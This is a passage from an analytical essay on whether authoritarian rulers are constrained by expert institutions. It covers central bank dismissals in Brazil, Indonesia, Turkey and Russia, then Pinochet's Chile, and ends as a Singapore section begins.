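Brazil's military seized power in 1964, when inflation was close to 90% a year. The regime's first president, Marshal Humberto Castelo Branco, left the economy to two economists, Roberto Campos and Octávio Gouvêa de Bulhões, who created a central bank. The law of 31 December 1964 gave the bank four directors. According to the Central Bank of Brazil's *Historical Composition of the Board of Governors*, they had to come from the appointed members of the National Monetary Council, the body that set monetary policy. Council members served fixed terms, so a new president could not simply replace them with his own people.

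Castelo Branco was due to leave office in March 1967, so he gave up little by accepting these terms. They mattered mainly for his successor, General Artur da Costa e Silva, who wanted faster growth and easier credit. Campos wrote in his memoirs that he had urged the general to keep the bank's first governor, Denio Nogueira, because the bank was the guardian of the currency. Costa e Silva replied that he himself was the guardian of the currency. This is one man's recollection, published almost thirty years later, but the dates fit it well. Costa e Silva took office on 15 March, and by 21 March Nogueira and his fellow directors had resigned under pressure.

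No one had to break the law, because a governor who expects years of obstruction from the whole government may leave even if a fixed term stops the president from dismissing him. In 1974 a new statute formalized the president's control by letting him appoint the bank's governors directly.

This seems to have done Costa e Silva almost no harm. Banco Central do Brasil's *Ernane Galvêas*, a volume in the bank's oral history, describes the following years as a time of greater emphasis on growth and fewer restrictions on credit. The economy grew by around 11% a year from 1968 to 1973, while inflation fell from about 25% to about 16%.

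This fits poorly with the idea that markets punish rulers who override central bankers. Brazil had idle factories and workers in 1967, so easier credit could raise output before it raised prices, as it had in Germany before 1936. Another likely reason is that Campos and Bulhões had introduced government bonds whose value rose with inflation. Investors who held them had less need to trust the central bank and less reason to pull their money out when its directors left.

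The bank also controlled only part of the money supply. Corazza, in *O Banco Central do Brasil*, explains that it shared central banking functions with Banco do Brasil, a state-controlled commercial bank, until the constitution of 1988. A president who wanted more credit for farmers could ask Banco do Brasil instead. The people most likely to object were Campos, Bulhões and the officers around Castelo Branco, but they had all just lost power, and the regime had already purged many of its opponents from Congress.

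### Indonesia, 1966–1998

General Suharto took power in Indonesia in stages from 1966, when inflation was above 600%. He gave economic policy to a group of economists from the University of Indonesia, several of whom had studied at Berkeley. They balanced the budget, cut inflation to about 10% by 1969 and won back foreign lenders. Suharto badly needed the loans, and lenders trusted the economists.

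Suharto needed the economists much less once the oil price rose. General Ibnu Sutowo ran the state oil company, Pertamina, with little supervision and spent its money on steel mills, tankers, hotels and the army's expenses. In 1972 the economists, backed by the IMF, won a rule requiring state companies to get approval for foreign loans of between one and fifteen years. Sutowo got around it by borrowing for less than a year at a time.

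In early 1975 Pertamina could not repay some of these short loans. Its total debts turned out to be about $10 billion, roughly a third of Indonesia's annual output. Suharto handed the problem to the economists and the central bank. He dismissed Sutowo a year later but never put him on trial. The economists had been right about the debts for three years, but they gained control of Pertamina only when foreign banks stopped renewing the loans.

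When oil prices fell in the 1980s, Suharto again let the economists take charge. They devalued the currency, cut tariffs and even handed much of the customs service's work to a Swiss company because the service was so corrupt. When money was plentiful again, he gave monopolies and tax exemptions to his children and friends, including a "national car" project for his youngest son in 1996. He probably did trust the economists, and they achieved a great deal, but he seldom let them touch his family's businesses unless lenders insisted.

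In November 1997, during the Asian financial crisis, Indonesia's government closed 16 banks under an IMF agreement, including some that belonged to Suharto's relatives. One of his sons sued the finance minister and the central bank governor, Soedradjad Djiwandono, and was soon running another bank. In December Suharto replaced four of the central bank's directors. A report on APSN (1997), a news archive, quotes an analyst who thought Suharto had "suddenly clipped" the governor's wings.

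The final dispute was over a currency board, under which a country fixes its exchange rate and issues money only against reserves of foreign currency. According to OMFIF's *US toppled Suharto but failed to learn lessons*, the rupiah had fallen from about 2,700 to the dollar to nearly 16,000. Steve Hanke, the American economist who wrote that article, had advised Suharto to adopt the board. Djiwandono opposed it, and Suharto dismissed him in February 1998. The Independent's *Indonesia sacks bank chief in currency row* reported that the president gave no reason and that the new governor was thought to favour the plan.

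The presidential decree dismissed Djiwandono "with honour" and cited the constitution and the central bank law of 1968 (Presiden Republik Indonesia, 1998). According to Srinivasa-Raghavan's *Hot money and cold sweat*, he found out from his wife, who had heard rumours and phoned him. He then waited a week to see the president. Suharto must have known about the objections to the plan. In *Bank Indonesia and the Crisis*, Djiwandono (2005) cites several people who told him that the president read the newspapers every morning after prayers.

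Suharto removed the governor easily but had more trouble getting the currency board. The IMF threatened to stop lending, and President Bill Clinton phoned him on 13 February to express "serious concerns", according to the transcript from the National Security Archive (1998). On 16 February the rupiah fell by as much as 24% before recovering some of the loss, according to *Indonesia resists U.S., IMF on plan to rescue economy* (Washington Times, 1998). *Suharto defies IMF* (Aglionby, 1998) reported that the government was still awarding lucrative contracts to political allies while its loans were at risk. Suharto gave up the currency board plan within weeks.

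Indonesia is the clearest example of constraint among the five countries. Suharto tried to set up the currency board and stopped because lenders could do him too much harm if he went ahead. But the lenders were protecting their own policy, and they did nothing to get Djiwandono his job back.

The experts also disagreed with one another, which helped Suharto. A currency board takes away the power to print money at will, so Hanke could present it as a stronger commitment than an independent central bank. Opponents replied that Indonesia lacked the reserves to defend the peg, and that rich insiders would exchange their rupiah for dollars at a favorable rate before the peg collapsed. A ruler who dislikes one expert's advice can often find another qualified expert who will give the opposite advice.

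Suharto resigned on 21 May, three months after the dismissal. The crisis was already ruinous, and he fell because of rioting after a rise in fuel prices, the shooting of student protesters and the desertion of 14 of his ministers, not because he had sacked a governor. A ruler in that position had little reason to worry about how dismissing a central banker would look five years later.

### Turkey, 2019–2026

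Turkey is a borderline case of autocracy, because President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has to win contested elections but few institutions can stop him between them. Replacing the central bank governor used to require a cabinet decision, but UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that new executive powers in 2018 let him do it alone.

Erdoğan's case is also an unusually clear test, because he had insisted for years that high interest rates cause inflation, while most economists think they reduce it. Any governor who raised rates was plainly acting against his wishes.

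In 2018 Turkey's central bank governor, Murat Çetinkaya, defied Erdoğan by raising the bank's rate to 24% as the lira collapsed during a dispute with the United States. Erdoğan tolerated this for about ten months, then dismissed him in July 2019, after the lira had steadied and inflation had begun to fall. Daily Sabah (2021), a newspaper close to the government, agreed with critics that Çetinkaya was dismissed for not cutting rates quickly enough. The crisis had protected him because overriding him might have made the lira's fall much worse, and he lost that protection once the lira stopped falling.

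His successor, Murat Uysal, lowered the rate to 8.25%. According to Cyprus Mail's *Revolving door* (2021), he reversed course as inflation picked up, and Erdoğan dismissed him in November 2020. Central Banking's *How Turkey’s president created chaos in economic policy-making* says all three governors dismissed between 2019 and 2021 were removed because they failed to follow the president's wishes. This explanation doesn't fit Uysal very well, because he had delivered most of the cuts Erdoğan wanted, the lira had just hit a record low, and the next governor raised rates much further. Erdoğan was more likely shifting the blame for a policy that was largely his own.

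The next governor was Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister. He raised the rate to 19% in just over four months and warned that past attempts to ease too early had brought inflation back. Erdoğan dismissed him on 20 March 2021, two days after the last increase. DW's *Turkey* (2021) noted that the replacement, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, shared the president's view of interest rates.

The lira fell by as much as 15% when markets reopened, and Kavcıoğlu waited six months before cutting the interest rate. He lowered it to 14% by the end of 2021 and 8.5% by early 2023. The lira lost more than 40% of its value against the dollar in 2021, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. To stop people from moving their savings into dollars, the government promised to compensate depositors if the lira fell, which shifted part of the cost of its fall to taxpayers.

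Erdoğan faced far worse consequences than Costa e Silva had, and they still did not stop him. Voters could have punished him in the May 2023 election, but he raised the minimum wage, let more than two million people retire early and won.

Erdoğan changed course within weeks of the election. He brought back Mehmet Şimşek, a finance minister whom investors trusted, and appointed a new central bank governor. By March 2024 the bank had raised its rate to 50%. Before the reversal, it had been selling dollars to support the lira, and its foreign reserves, net of what it owed, had fallen below zero, so Turkey needed lenders again. But with the election over, Erdoğan also had less to gain from cheap credit. The gain from overriding the bank (G) fell just as the override cost (C) rose, and it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the reversal.

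The orthodox policy has now lasted more than three years. The bank cut its rate by one percentage point to 36% on 22 October 2026 (Daily Sabah, *Turkish central bank cuts interest rates amid easing inflation*, 2026). Annual inflation was 31.75% in July, when the bank was aiming for 26% by the end of the year (Hürriyet Daily News, *Central Bank vows to maintain tight policy*, 2026). By October it was 29.8% (Liberal TR Haber, *CBRT Governor Karahan Outlines Türkiye’s Inflation and Rate Outlook*, 2026). Fatih Karahan, governor since February 2024, promised in London on 28 November to keep policy tight until prices are stable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Central Bank to maintain tight policy, Karahan says*).

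Turkey's interest rates are now well above inflation, a policy Erdoğan used to denounce. Unless he has changed his mind about economics, which is possible, he is probably constrained by investors and the memory of 2022. That constraint may weaken as inflation falls and the next election approaches. The law that allowed him to dismiss Ağbal overnight is still in force.

The experts' influence also does not extend beyond monetary policy. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's main rival, and Karahan had no say in the decision. When investors pulled their money out, the central bank spent tens of billions of dollars defending the lira and then raised its interest rate.

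### Russia, 2014–2026

Elvira Nabiullina has headed Russia's central bank since 2013, longer than many governors in democracies serve. She has repeatedly set interest rates that Russian industrialists consider ruinous, and President Vladimir Putin has kept her in the job.

Her first big test came in December 2014, when falling oil prices and sanctions over Crimea made the rouble collapse. The bank raised its key rate from 10.5% to 17% overnight. Putin publicly defended the bank but said it could have acted sooner. Within weeks a veteran banker had taken over monetary policy from the official in charge, and by the end of January the bank had cut the rate to 15%. Many observers saw these changes as a concession to the banks and companies that had complained.

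In February 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze roughly half of Russia's foreign reserves. The central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20%, and the authorities stopped people from moving most of their money abroad. As the panic passed, the bank cut the rate, which was down to 7.5% by September. Press reports at the time said that Nabiullina had tried to resign and that Putin had refused. He nominated her for another five years. If those reports are true, Putin could dismiss her more easily than she could resign.

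The longest conflict began in 2023, as spending on the war pushed up wages and prices. The bank raised its rate to 21% by October 2024. Sergei Chemezov, who runs the arms conglomerate Rostec and has known Putin since the 1980s, warned that borrowing at such rates would bankrupt most of Rostec's companies. That December, analysts expected another increase, to 23%. Putin said the day before the decision that he hoped it would be balanced, and the bank kept the rate at 21%.

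Nabiullina explained the decision by saying that lending had already slowed sharply. It had slowed, and later data gave her some support, but a governor who had given in to the president would have offered the same explanation. This is the only time in these years when Putin seems to have wanted something different from what the bank was about to do, and the outcome was the one he wanted.

The rate has since come down to 14%, and the complaints have continued. By June 2026 rumours about Nabiullina's future were widespread enough that *Факты и слухи в интриге с Набиуллиной* (2026), in the Moscow newspaper Независимая газета, tried to separate them from the facts. Asked about the calls for lower rates, she said that the bank did not regard them as pressure and made its own decisions (Дмитерко и Галустян, *Набиуллина рассказала об отношении ЦБ к призывам бизнеса снизить ключевую ставку*, 2026).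 According to *В Кремлі на неї тиснуть* (2026), the head of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, said in July that business would not survive a rate of 14%. The article's publisher, 24 Канал, is a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in making Russia's economy look weak.

Later that month Putin publicly backed her strategy of avoiding high inflation, according to the Lithuanian outlet 15min (*Tokių Putino žodžių apie ekonomiką nesitikėjo*). The bank kept the rate at 14% in October. Some people at the meeting even favoured raising it, according to the government's own newspaper, Российская газета (*Ключевая ставка и "самое неприятное" для экономики. Главные заявления главы ЦБ*, 2026). On 9 November Nabiullina told the Duma, the lower house of parliament, that cutting the rate too fast could hurt the economy (Петрова, *Опасность быстрого снижения ключевой ставки, рост цен, влияние атак БПЛА на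 экономику*, 2026).

On this evidence, Putin seems to agree with Russia's central bank more than he is constrained by it. Nabiullina's open opponents are industrialists, bankers and deputies, and Putin has mostly taken her side against them. He has his own reasons to oppose inflation, which is unpopular with pensioners and state employees and which older Russians remember destroying their savings in the 1990s. It also suits him if people blame her, rather than the war, for expensive loans.

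High interest rates hurt Putin less than they hurt most borrowers, which keeps G low. The government can pay for the war through taxes and by selling bonds to state-controlled banks, and it subsidises loans to industries it wants to protect. This resembles the "seesaw effect" that Acemoglu and colleagues found in other countries. Putin decides how much to spend on the war, and Nabiullina sets the interest rate in response. She said in June that the state budget was pushing up the key rate (Независимая газета, *Набиуллина объяснила, как на ключевую ставку давит бюджет*, 2026).

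The best argument that Putin is constrained is that dismissing Elvira Nabiullina, the central bank governor, might frighten Russians into withdrawing their savings or buying foreign currency. Sanctions have driven away most Western lenders, so the savers who could punish him are now mainly in Russia. They may well be part of why he keeps her, but nobody has seen him want much lower interest rates and hold back. A better test may come in June 2027, when her term ends and he can choose someone more compliant without dismissing anyone.

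### What made overriding expensive

Experts had the most influence in these countries when the ruler needed money from lenders who could refuse. Suharto turned to economists in 1966, 1975 and the 1980s, and Erdoğan tolerated high interest rates in 2018 and again from 2023. Experts had the least influence when the central bank could create the money the ruler wanted, as it could for Hitler.

The worked example under the first position showed how an emergency can raise the ruler's gain from overriding the experts. A war does this when the ruler can pay for it by printing money. But a currency crisis also raises what the ruler stands to lose from an override, sometimes by more than it raises the gain.

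The law rarely stopped rulers from removing governors. Hitler, Suharto and Erdoğan used legal powers to do so, and Costa e Silva got around a fixed term by securing a resignation. Being right didn't help the experts much either. The Reichsbank's directors, the Indonesian economists who tried to limit Pertamina's borrowing, and Ağbal all gave accurate warnings that the ruler ignored.

The five cases are a poor test of whether a ruling party or a junta can protect experts, because none of these rulers had colleagues who were both willing and able to block him. The closest equivalent was the IMF in Indonesia.

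| Country | What the ruler wanted | What the experts did | How the ruler responded | Cost to the ruler | Who else could object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, 1939 | Central bank money for rearmament | Demanded an end to it in writing | Dismissed three directors and took legal control of the bank | Small at the time; the currency collapsed after his death | Bankers and the finance minister, with no power over him |
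| Brazil, 1967 | Easier credit and faster growth | Relied on their fixed terms | Pressed them to resign | Almost none for several years | Allies of the previous president, out of office |
| Indonesia, 1998 | A currency board | The governor opposed it | Dismissed the governor, then dropped the plan | A falling rupiah and the threat of losing IMF loans | The IMF and the United States, with real power |
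| Turkey, 2019–2026 | Low interest rates | Raised rates in 2018 and 2020–21 | Dismissed three governors; returned to high rates in 2023 | Inflation above 85% and exhausted reserves | Investors at any time; voters at elections |
| Russia, 2014–2026 | Mostly the same as the central bank | Kept rates high despite industrial lobbies | Kept the governor and usually backed her | Complaints from industry about high rates | Industrialists, who could only lobby; savers, who could withdraw their money |

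## Chile: the economists, the junta and the 1980 constitution

General Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, but unlike Hitler or Suharto, he shared power with men who commanded their own forces. The heads of the army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973 and formed a junta. Pinochet, who led the army, soon became president as well.

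Pinochet left the economy largely to a group of economists known as the Chicago Boys, because many of them had studied at the University of Chicago. In 1988 he lost a vote on whether he should stay in office, and he left. His departure does not by itself show that listening to experts had taught him to accept limits. Something else may have constrained him even if the economists did not, so it is better to look at them separately from the junta and its constitution.

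### The economists take charge

Under an agreement signed in 1955, 26 students from Chile went to Chicago between 1956 and 1964, according to the online magazine ProMarket. Juan Gabriel Valdés, a former Chilean foreign minister who wrote a book about them, says they came home with "a sense of mission". They took over the economics school of the Catholic University in Santiago. Months before the coup, some of them wrote an economic programme for a group of businessmen in touch with the plotters. Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea (2024), in *Can Powerful Dictators Escape ‘The Market as Prison’?*, report that naval officers had refused to go ahead without an economic programme.

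At first the economists only advised more cautious ministers. Then the price of copper, Chile's main export, fell by about half while the price of oil quadrupled. In April 1975 Pinochet chose deep spending cuts and rapid privatisation, which supporters called shock treatment. He gave the finance minister, Jorge Cauas, extraordinary powers by decree, and made Sergio de Castro, the leading Chicago Boy, economy minister.

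Pinochet knew little economics. Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea think he backed the economists for two reasons. First, many foreign lenders were avoiding the regime, but the financial groups behind the economists could still borrow abroad. Second, backing the economists set him apart from General Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander and his main rival in the junta, who wanted the state to keep a large role in the economy.

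*The History of Chile*, by Caputo and Saravia, shows that the cure was very painful. Output fell by 13% in 1975, partly because of the copper price, and inflation was still 343% at the end of the year. Wages and contract payments rose automatically with past inflation, which kept prices rising.

De Castro, by then finance minister, tried to break this habit with the exchange rate. In 1978 he announced how fast the peso would lose value, and in June 1979 the government fixed it at 39 to the dollar. If the rate did not change, Chilean firms could not raise their prices much faster than foreign competitors without losing customers. Inflation dropped below 10% in 1981.

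But wages kept rising with past inflation while the peso stayed fixed, so Chilean goods became expensive and imports cheap. Banks borrowed dollars abroad and lent them to households and firms. Private foreign debt rose from 10.5% of GDP in 1975 to 41.8% in 1982. The government was running a surplus, so the problem was not the usual one of a ruler printing money to pay for his spending.

| Period | Economic policy | Output | Inflation | Unemployment |
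| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | Shock treatment | Fell 13% | 343% | About 15% |
| 1979–1981 | Peso fixed to the dollar | Grew 7.8% a year | Fell from 39% to 9.5% | Above 10% |
| 1982–1983 | Fixed rate abandoned, banks rescued | Fell 11% in 1982 | 27% in 1983 | Nearly 20% in 1982 |
| 1985–1989 | Return to market policies | Grew more than 6% a year | About 20% a year | Fell below 10% |

### The crash of 1982

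In 1981 a world recession pushed copper prices down while interest rates on Chile's foreign loans rose. De Castro kept the peso at 39 to the dollar. In April 1982 Pinochet dismissed all 16 members of his cabinet. The Christian Science Monitor's *Chilean President dissolves Cabinet* (1982) described this as the seventh such dismissal in nine years and apparently a response to criticism of the economy. Sergio de la Cuadra replaced De Castro, and the government's newspaper, La Nación (1982), reported de la Cuadra's swearing-in two days later.

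De la Cuadra, the new minister, was also a committed free-market economist, so Pinochet had not yet abandoned that school of thought. The policy changed in June, when the government devalued the peso by 18%, a step it "had rejected time and again", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chile's economy goes into tailspin*. Within three months a dollar cost 63 pesos. A firm that had borrowed a million dollars now owed 63 million pesos instead of 39 million, just as its customers were running out of money.

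Many such firms could not pay, and their banks failed with them. In January 1983 the state took over or closed several of the largest banks, including those of the two groups that had gained most from the economists' reforms. The central bank bought bad loans worth about a quarter of GDP. In 1985 alone its losses equalled 18% of GDP, mostly because of the rescue.

Pinochet then changed finance ministers five times between April 1982 and February 1985. Country Studies' *The Debt Crisis* describes how the government tried several exchange-rate systems, including a floating rate, and designed policies to revive manufacturing. It also raised import tariffs, which the Chicago Boys had spent years cutting, from 10% to 35%. None of this helped much, and in early 1985 Pinochet turned to Hernán Büchi, a pragmatic supporter of free markets who had studied business at Columbia University. Büchi cut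 tariffs again, sold more state companies and let the peso fall gradually so that exporters could compete.

Pinochet's need for foreign lenders may also explain his return to market policies, so the return does not by itself show that he could not do without the economists. His government had signed an agreement with the IMF and promised to pay its foreign debt in full, and it had to reschedule that debt in 1983, 1985 and 1989. A finance minister whom banks trusted was valuable to him in these years, as Suharto's economists had been when Indonesia's oil money ran out.

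### Did the economists bind Pinochet?

For most of this period the economists and Pinochet wanted the same things, so his gain from overriding them (G) was close to zero. When their policy failed, he dismissed de Castro, and there is no sign that the dismissal itself harmed him. The fixed exchange rate was harder to give up, because ending it ruined borrowers with dollar debts. That made it a constraint of a kind, but it is unclear whether Pinochet had wanted to abandon it earlier.

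The economists probably needed Pinochet more than he needed them. Bunk, in a reprinted review of Sebastian Edwards's book *The Chile Project*, writes that a democratic government would have fallen in 1982. Huneeus (1998), in *Tecnócratas y políticos en un régimen autoritario*, stresses how much the reforms relied on force. State agents murdered Tucapel Jiménez, the main opposition trade unionist, in February 1982, when he was close to uniting the unions. During protests in August 1983 the army put 18,000 soldiers on the streets of Santiago, and dozens of people died. The economists had no troops, and their programme might not have lasted a year if Chileans had been able to vote on it freely.

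Huneeus also doubts that the economists were neutral experts. Many belonged to a conservative student movement that the lawyer Jaime Guzmán had founded at the Catholic University. They gathered in the state planning office, which recruited young professionals and placed them throughout the government. Between 1973 and 1989 the office signed 14 agreements with the Catholic University, worth about $12.7 million, and none with the economics institute of the University of Chile, where some opponents of the regime worked. Huneeus argues that the group expected elections to return and meant to win them. On this reading, the economists were political partners with their own plans, which made them loyal to the regime but not simply obedient to Pinochet.

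The publisher's description of Valdés's *Pinochet's Economists* likewise credits the transformation to both the economists' ideological mission and Pinochet's authoritarianism. Silva (2009), in *In the Name of Reason*, calls the Chicago Boys the architects of the regime's economic policy, but argues that technocrats in general rule only through politicians. Neither account describes economists who could stop Pinochet from doing what he was determined to do.

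The best evidence the other way comes from October 1980, when the junta met in secret to discuss replacing state pensions with individual savings accounts run by private companies. Pinochet said, "Who will manage the money? That gets me nervous." He feared that the heads of the two largest financial groups would get hold of workers' savings, and suggested that a state body such as the central bank might hold the money instead. Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea counted 14 times that he raised such concerns in that session. The junta approved the reform anyway, with private companies managing the money.

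They conclude that Pinochet had become constrained by the market he had helped to create. By 1978 the two business groups held 48% of private banking assets and more than 37% of the assets of Chile's 250 largest companies, and he needed them to keep investing. In the weeks before the session, *El Mercurio*, a newspaper owned by another business group, ran editorials calling for more investment and pension reform.

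If this is right, Pinochet was constrained by the owners of capital rather than by the economists as experts. But his motive is an inference from the size of the groups and the newspaper campaign, and in the quoted remarks he never mentions a fear of losing investment. He may simply have been persuaded. José Piñera, the labour minister and a former executive of one of the groups, assured the junta that the change would cost the state nothing, but the state had to go on paying existing pensioners while most workers' contributions went into the new accounts. The armed forces kept their own state-run pensions, so the officers were not putting their own retirement at risk.

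The groups could pressure Pinochet only while they had access to foreign credit. When they lost it, his government seized their banks.

### A junta that had to agree

Leigh, a member of the junta, held up the individual pension accounts that Pinochet's own economic team badly wanted. He had once called the idea madness. A general close to him ran the labour ministry until 1976 and backed a rival plan, in which workers' own non-profit bodies would manage the money. According to that general, the economists did not dare to touch the reform for two years after he left the ministry. They got their way only after Leigh lost his seat in the junta in July 1978.

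Barros found this kind of power throughout the junta's records. Most scholars had described a one-man dictatorship in which the other commanders signed whatever Pinochet sent them. Barros largely agreed when he began his research, but he gradually changed his mind as he read the regime's own papers. Late in his research, a retired officer lent him the junta's minutes. Barros compared them with extracts he had already seen at Chile's constitutional court, and the text was identical. He thinks he would probably have made the same argument without the minutes, but with much weaker support.

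Chile's army, navy and air force had long been separate services, each with its own commander and interests, and none wanted to take orders from another. So in 1974 and 1975 they agreed on rules for dividing power. Pinochet got the presidency, and with it control of the ministries. The junta kept the power to make laws and change the constitution, and had to use it unanimously. To pass a law, Pinochet therefore needed the support of all three other commanders, instead of the two he would have needed under majority rule.

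This fits the veto-player model described under the third position, but Chile's commanders could back a veto in the junta with ships, aircraft and men, which most ruling parties and parliaments lack. In the foreword to Barros's book, the political scientist Adam Przeworski points out that communist constitutions also divided power on paper, while a single party controlled every part of the state.

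A veto protects people only if someone who holds it wants to protect them. The commanders agreed on crushing the left, and nothing checked them when they agreed. The Supreme Court could in theory strike down laws that violated the 1925 constitution, but the junta could change that constitution whenever it liked. Relatives of people taken by soldiers or secret police could petition the courts for their release, but judges rejected nearly all of several thousand petitions. Official commissions later counted about 3,200 people whom the regime had killed or made to disappear.

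The unanimity rule also gave the commanders no say over what happened outside the law. The secret police, DINA, answered directly to Pinochet and needed no vote in the junta to murder opponents in Chile and abroad. Its victims included Orlando Letelier, Allende's former foreign minister, who was killed in Washington in 1976.

### The comptroller who said no

Another body of experts, the comptroller general's audit office, was supposed to keep Chile's government within the law. It also checked whether presidential decrees were legal before they took effect. The office kept working under the dictatorship.

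In December 1977 the United Nations condemned Chile over human rights. Pinochet responded by calling a national vote for 4 January 1978, in which Chileans would declare whether they supported him against this "international aggression". Leigh and the navy commander, Admiral José Toribio Merino, objected. A law would have needed their votes, so Pinochet used a decree. The comptroller, Héctor Humeres, refused to approve it.

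Humeres had done what experts can do according to the third position. He had identified where the president was exceeding his powers, and two men with forces of their own already agreed with him. Pinochet retired Humeres and replaced him with Sergio Fernández, the labour minister. Fernández approved the decree within days, the vote went ahead, and the government announced that three-quarters of voters had supported Pinochet. A few months later, Pinochet made Fernández interior minister.

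The two commanders had protested but taken no further action, perhaps because they thought a public split so soon after the UN vote was more dangerous than the decree. In July 1978 Pinochet removed Leigh, who had been calling for a timetable for returning to civilian rule. Most of the air force's generals left with him.

These months are the best evidence for the view that Pinochet held personal power. Supporters of this view also point out that he controlled army promotions, so he could retire any general who might become a rival. Schiappacasse and Sánchez-Ancochea, writing more than twenty years after Barros, still describe "one-man rule".

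Barros's account can accommodate some of this. Pinochet needed the support of Merino and the head of the police to dismiss Leigh. The new air force commander, General Fernando Matthei, inherited Leigh's vote and had the same reasons to avoid becoming subordinate to the army. But Matthei and Merino must have learned from Leigh's dismissal in 1978 that it was risky to resist Pinochet alone.

### A constitution that outgrew its authors

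Pinochet also tried to take both executive and legislative power for himself. Barros shows that the navy and air force commanders stopped him, and treats the 1980 constitution as the compromise that ended the dispute. The constitution kept the junta's separate commanders and unanimity rule, so to outsiders it seemed only to keep Pinochet in office.

Barros recounts that voters approved the constitution on 11 September 1980, in a plebiscite held without electoral registers and under a state of emergency. It took effect six months later. Most of the text described a future civilian democracy, limited by unelected senators and a National Security Council that included the military. Temporary articles kept Pinochet as president for eight more years. The commanders would then nominate a candidate for the next term, and the public would vote yes or no.

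Two clauses of the constitution mattered more than they seemed to. One required voters to approve amendments, so the junta could no longer change the constitution by itself. The other required a new Constitutional Tribunal to review the most important laws, including those on elections, before they took effect. Barros notes that the regime's opponents thought all this was a façade, and in 1981 they had good reason to.

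Pinochet chose one of the Tribunal's seven members, the junta chose one, the National Security Council chose two, and the Supreme Court chose three from among its own judges. All seven owed their places to the regime or to a court that had been very friendly to it. If experts are only as independent as the people who appoint them, the Tribunal should not have opposed the regime.

In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal reviewed the junta's bill on the electoral court, which would supervise voting and certify results. Under the bill, the court would have started work with the first congressional elections, after the plebiscite on the next president, so the government would have run and counted that plebiscite itself, as it had in 1980. The Tribunal ruled by a narrow majority that the court had to be in place for the plebiscite too. In later rulings on voter registration, political parties and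 the conduct of the vote, it struck out parts of other junta bills.

The junta complied. Pinochet could remove Humeres on his own, but he needed others' help to replace a majority of the judges. Openly defying the Tribunal would have required the other commanders' consent, and Merino and Matthei had little to gain by giving it. Przeworski similarly argues in his foreword that the junta as a whole could have done as it liked, but its members differed too much to act together against their own rules.

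A less flattering explanation is that in 1985 nobody in the government thought the ruling would matter. Pinochet expected to win the plebiscite, and an honest count would make the victory more convincing. If this is right, he had little to gain from overriding the judges when they ruled, and their ruling on procedure constrained him only later.

### The night of the plebiscite

The opposition had argued for years about whether to take part. The Tribunal's rulings gave the opposition registers it could check, observers at the polling stations and a court outside the government to certify the result. More than seven million people registered. The commanders nominated Pinochet, although Merino and Matthei had suggested a civilian might do better.

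Pinochet lost the plebiscite of 5 October 1988 by about 55% to 43%. Accepting the result meant giving up another eight years as president, so he now had much to gain from overriding the rules. Declassified US reports from the days before the vote describe plans to use disorder as an excuse for stopping it. On the evening of the vote, the government held back results that showed him losing.

Shortly before the commanders met at the presidential palace that night, Matthei told journalists that the "No" seemed to have won. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet then asked the commanders to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and Matthei tore it up. Pinochet accepted the result.

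This meets the test of constraint better than anything the economists did. Pinochet wanted another outcome, apparently tried to get it, and gave up when the other commanders would not help him. To go on alone, he would have had to set the army against the navy and air force, with most voters also against him. Losing was also more bearable because the constitution let him stay on as head of the army, which he did until 1998, and a 1978 amnesty protected officers from prosecution for many of the regime's worst crimes.

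Without the judges, Pinochet might never have faced a vote count he could not control, though they did not force him out. Matthei could announce the defeat with confidence because independent counts agreed on it. Barros concludes that institutions can limit a dictatorship if its leadership is shared. Supporters of the personal-power view are right about the army, the secret police and much of daily government, but they have trouble explaining why Pinochet left the presidency if his power was unlimited.

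### Binding the next government

The 1980 constitution provided for an autonomous central bank, but the junta did not pass the law creating one until October 1989. By then Pinochet had lost the plebiscite, and the opposition was likely to win the election two months later.

Boylan's *Holding Democracy Hostage* (1998) argues that this timing was deliberate. Authoritarian elites who know they will soon lose power, and fear a populist government, create an autonomous central bank to constrain their successors. Boylan's *Defusing Democracy* compares Chile with Mexico, where the ruling party reformed the central bank in 1993. Mexico's rulers faced a more distant and uncertain threat from democracy, and they gave their bank less autonomy.

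The new Chilean law gave the central bank's five board members ten-year terms, put them outside the finance minister's control, and barred the bank from lending to the government. For most of Pinochet's previous sixteen years in power, the bank had followed government instructions, and it had carried much of the cost of rescuing commercial banks after 1982. Pinochet gave up this control when he had only five months left in power. Singapore's leaders made a similar choice soon afterwards, when they acted to protect their country's reserves from future governments.

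Boylan's explanation can hold even if the economists were sincere. Country Studies' *The Central Bank and Monetary Policy* describes a worry among many scholars and politicians in the late 1980s that partisan politicians with a short-term outlook would take over monetary policy after the military left. The regime also negotiated the first board with the opposition, which got two of the five seats. Perhaps this is why the elected governments left the bank alone, although changing its status would also have required votes in a Senate where Pinochet's appointees helped to block reform.

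Inflation fell from 22% in 1991 to 3.5% ten years later. Caputo and Saravia credit the central bank's steadily lower inflation targets, along with careful budgets and favourable conditions abroad. Pinochet's government designed the bank, but it operated under presidents whom voters and courts could restrain, and he never had to govern with it in place.

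## Singapore: expert government by a ruling party

Singapore's leaders wrote rules to protect the state's money from future governments about a year after Pinochet's regime did. Unlike Pinochet, they stayed in power, so they had to govern under those rules themselves. The People's Action Party (PAP) has won every general election since 1959, and in May 2025 it took 87 of the 97 elected seats in parliament.

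People who think rulers can respect expertise without being forced to often cite Singapore. Its income per head rose from about US$500 at independence in 1965 to about US$90,000 in 2024. Inflation is usually low, corruption is rare, and its ministers have included economists, engineers and surgeons.

Scholars dispute whether Singapore is an autocracy. Officials count the votes honestly, and opposition candidates win some seats. But the government has detained critics without trial, and its leaders have sued opponents for defamation. No election or court has come close to removing the PAP from power.

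Singapore is hard to judge because its leading experts were largely members of the government. Hitler and Schacht came to want different things, so their conflict showed who would win. If the chief economist is also the finance minister, years of sound policy are very weak evidence of what would happen if experts and rulers disagreed.

### Experts in the cabinet

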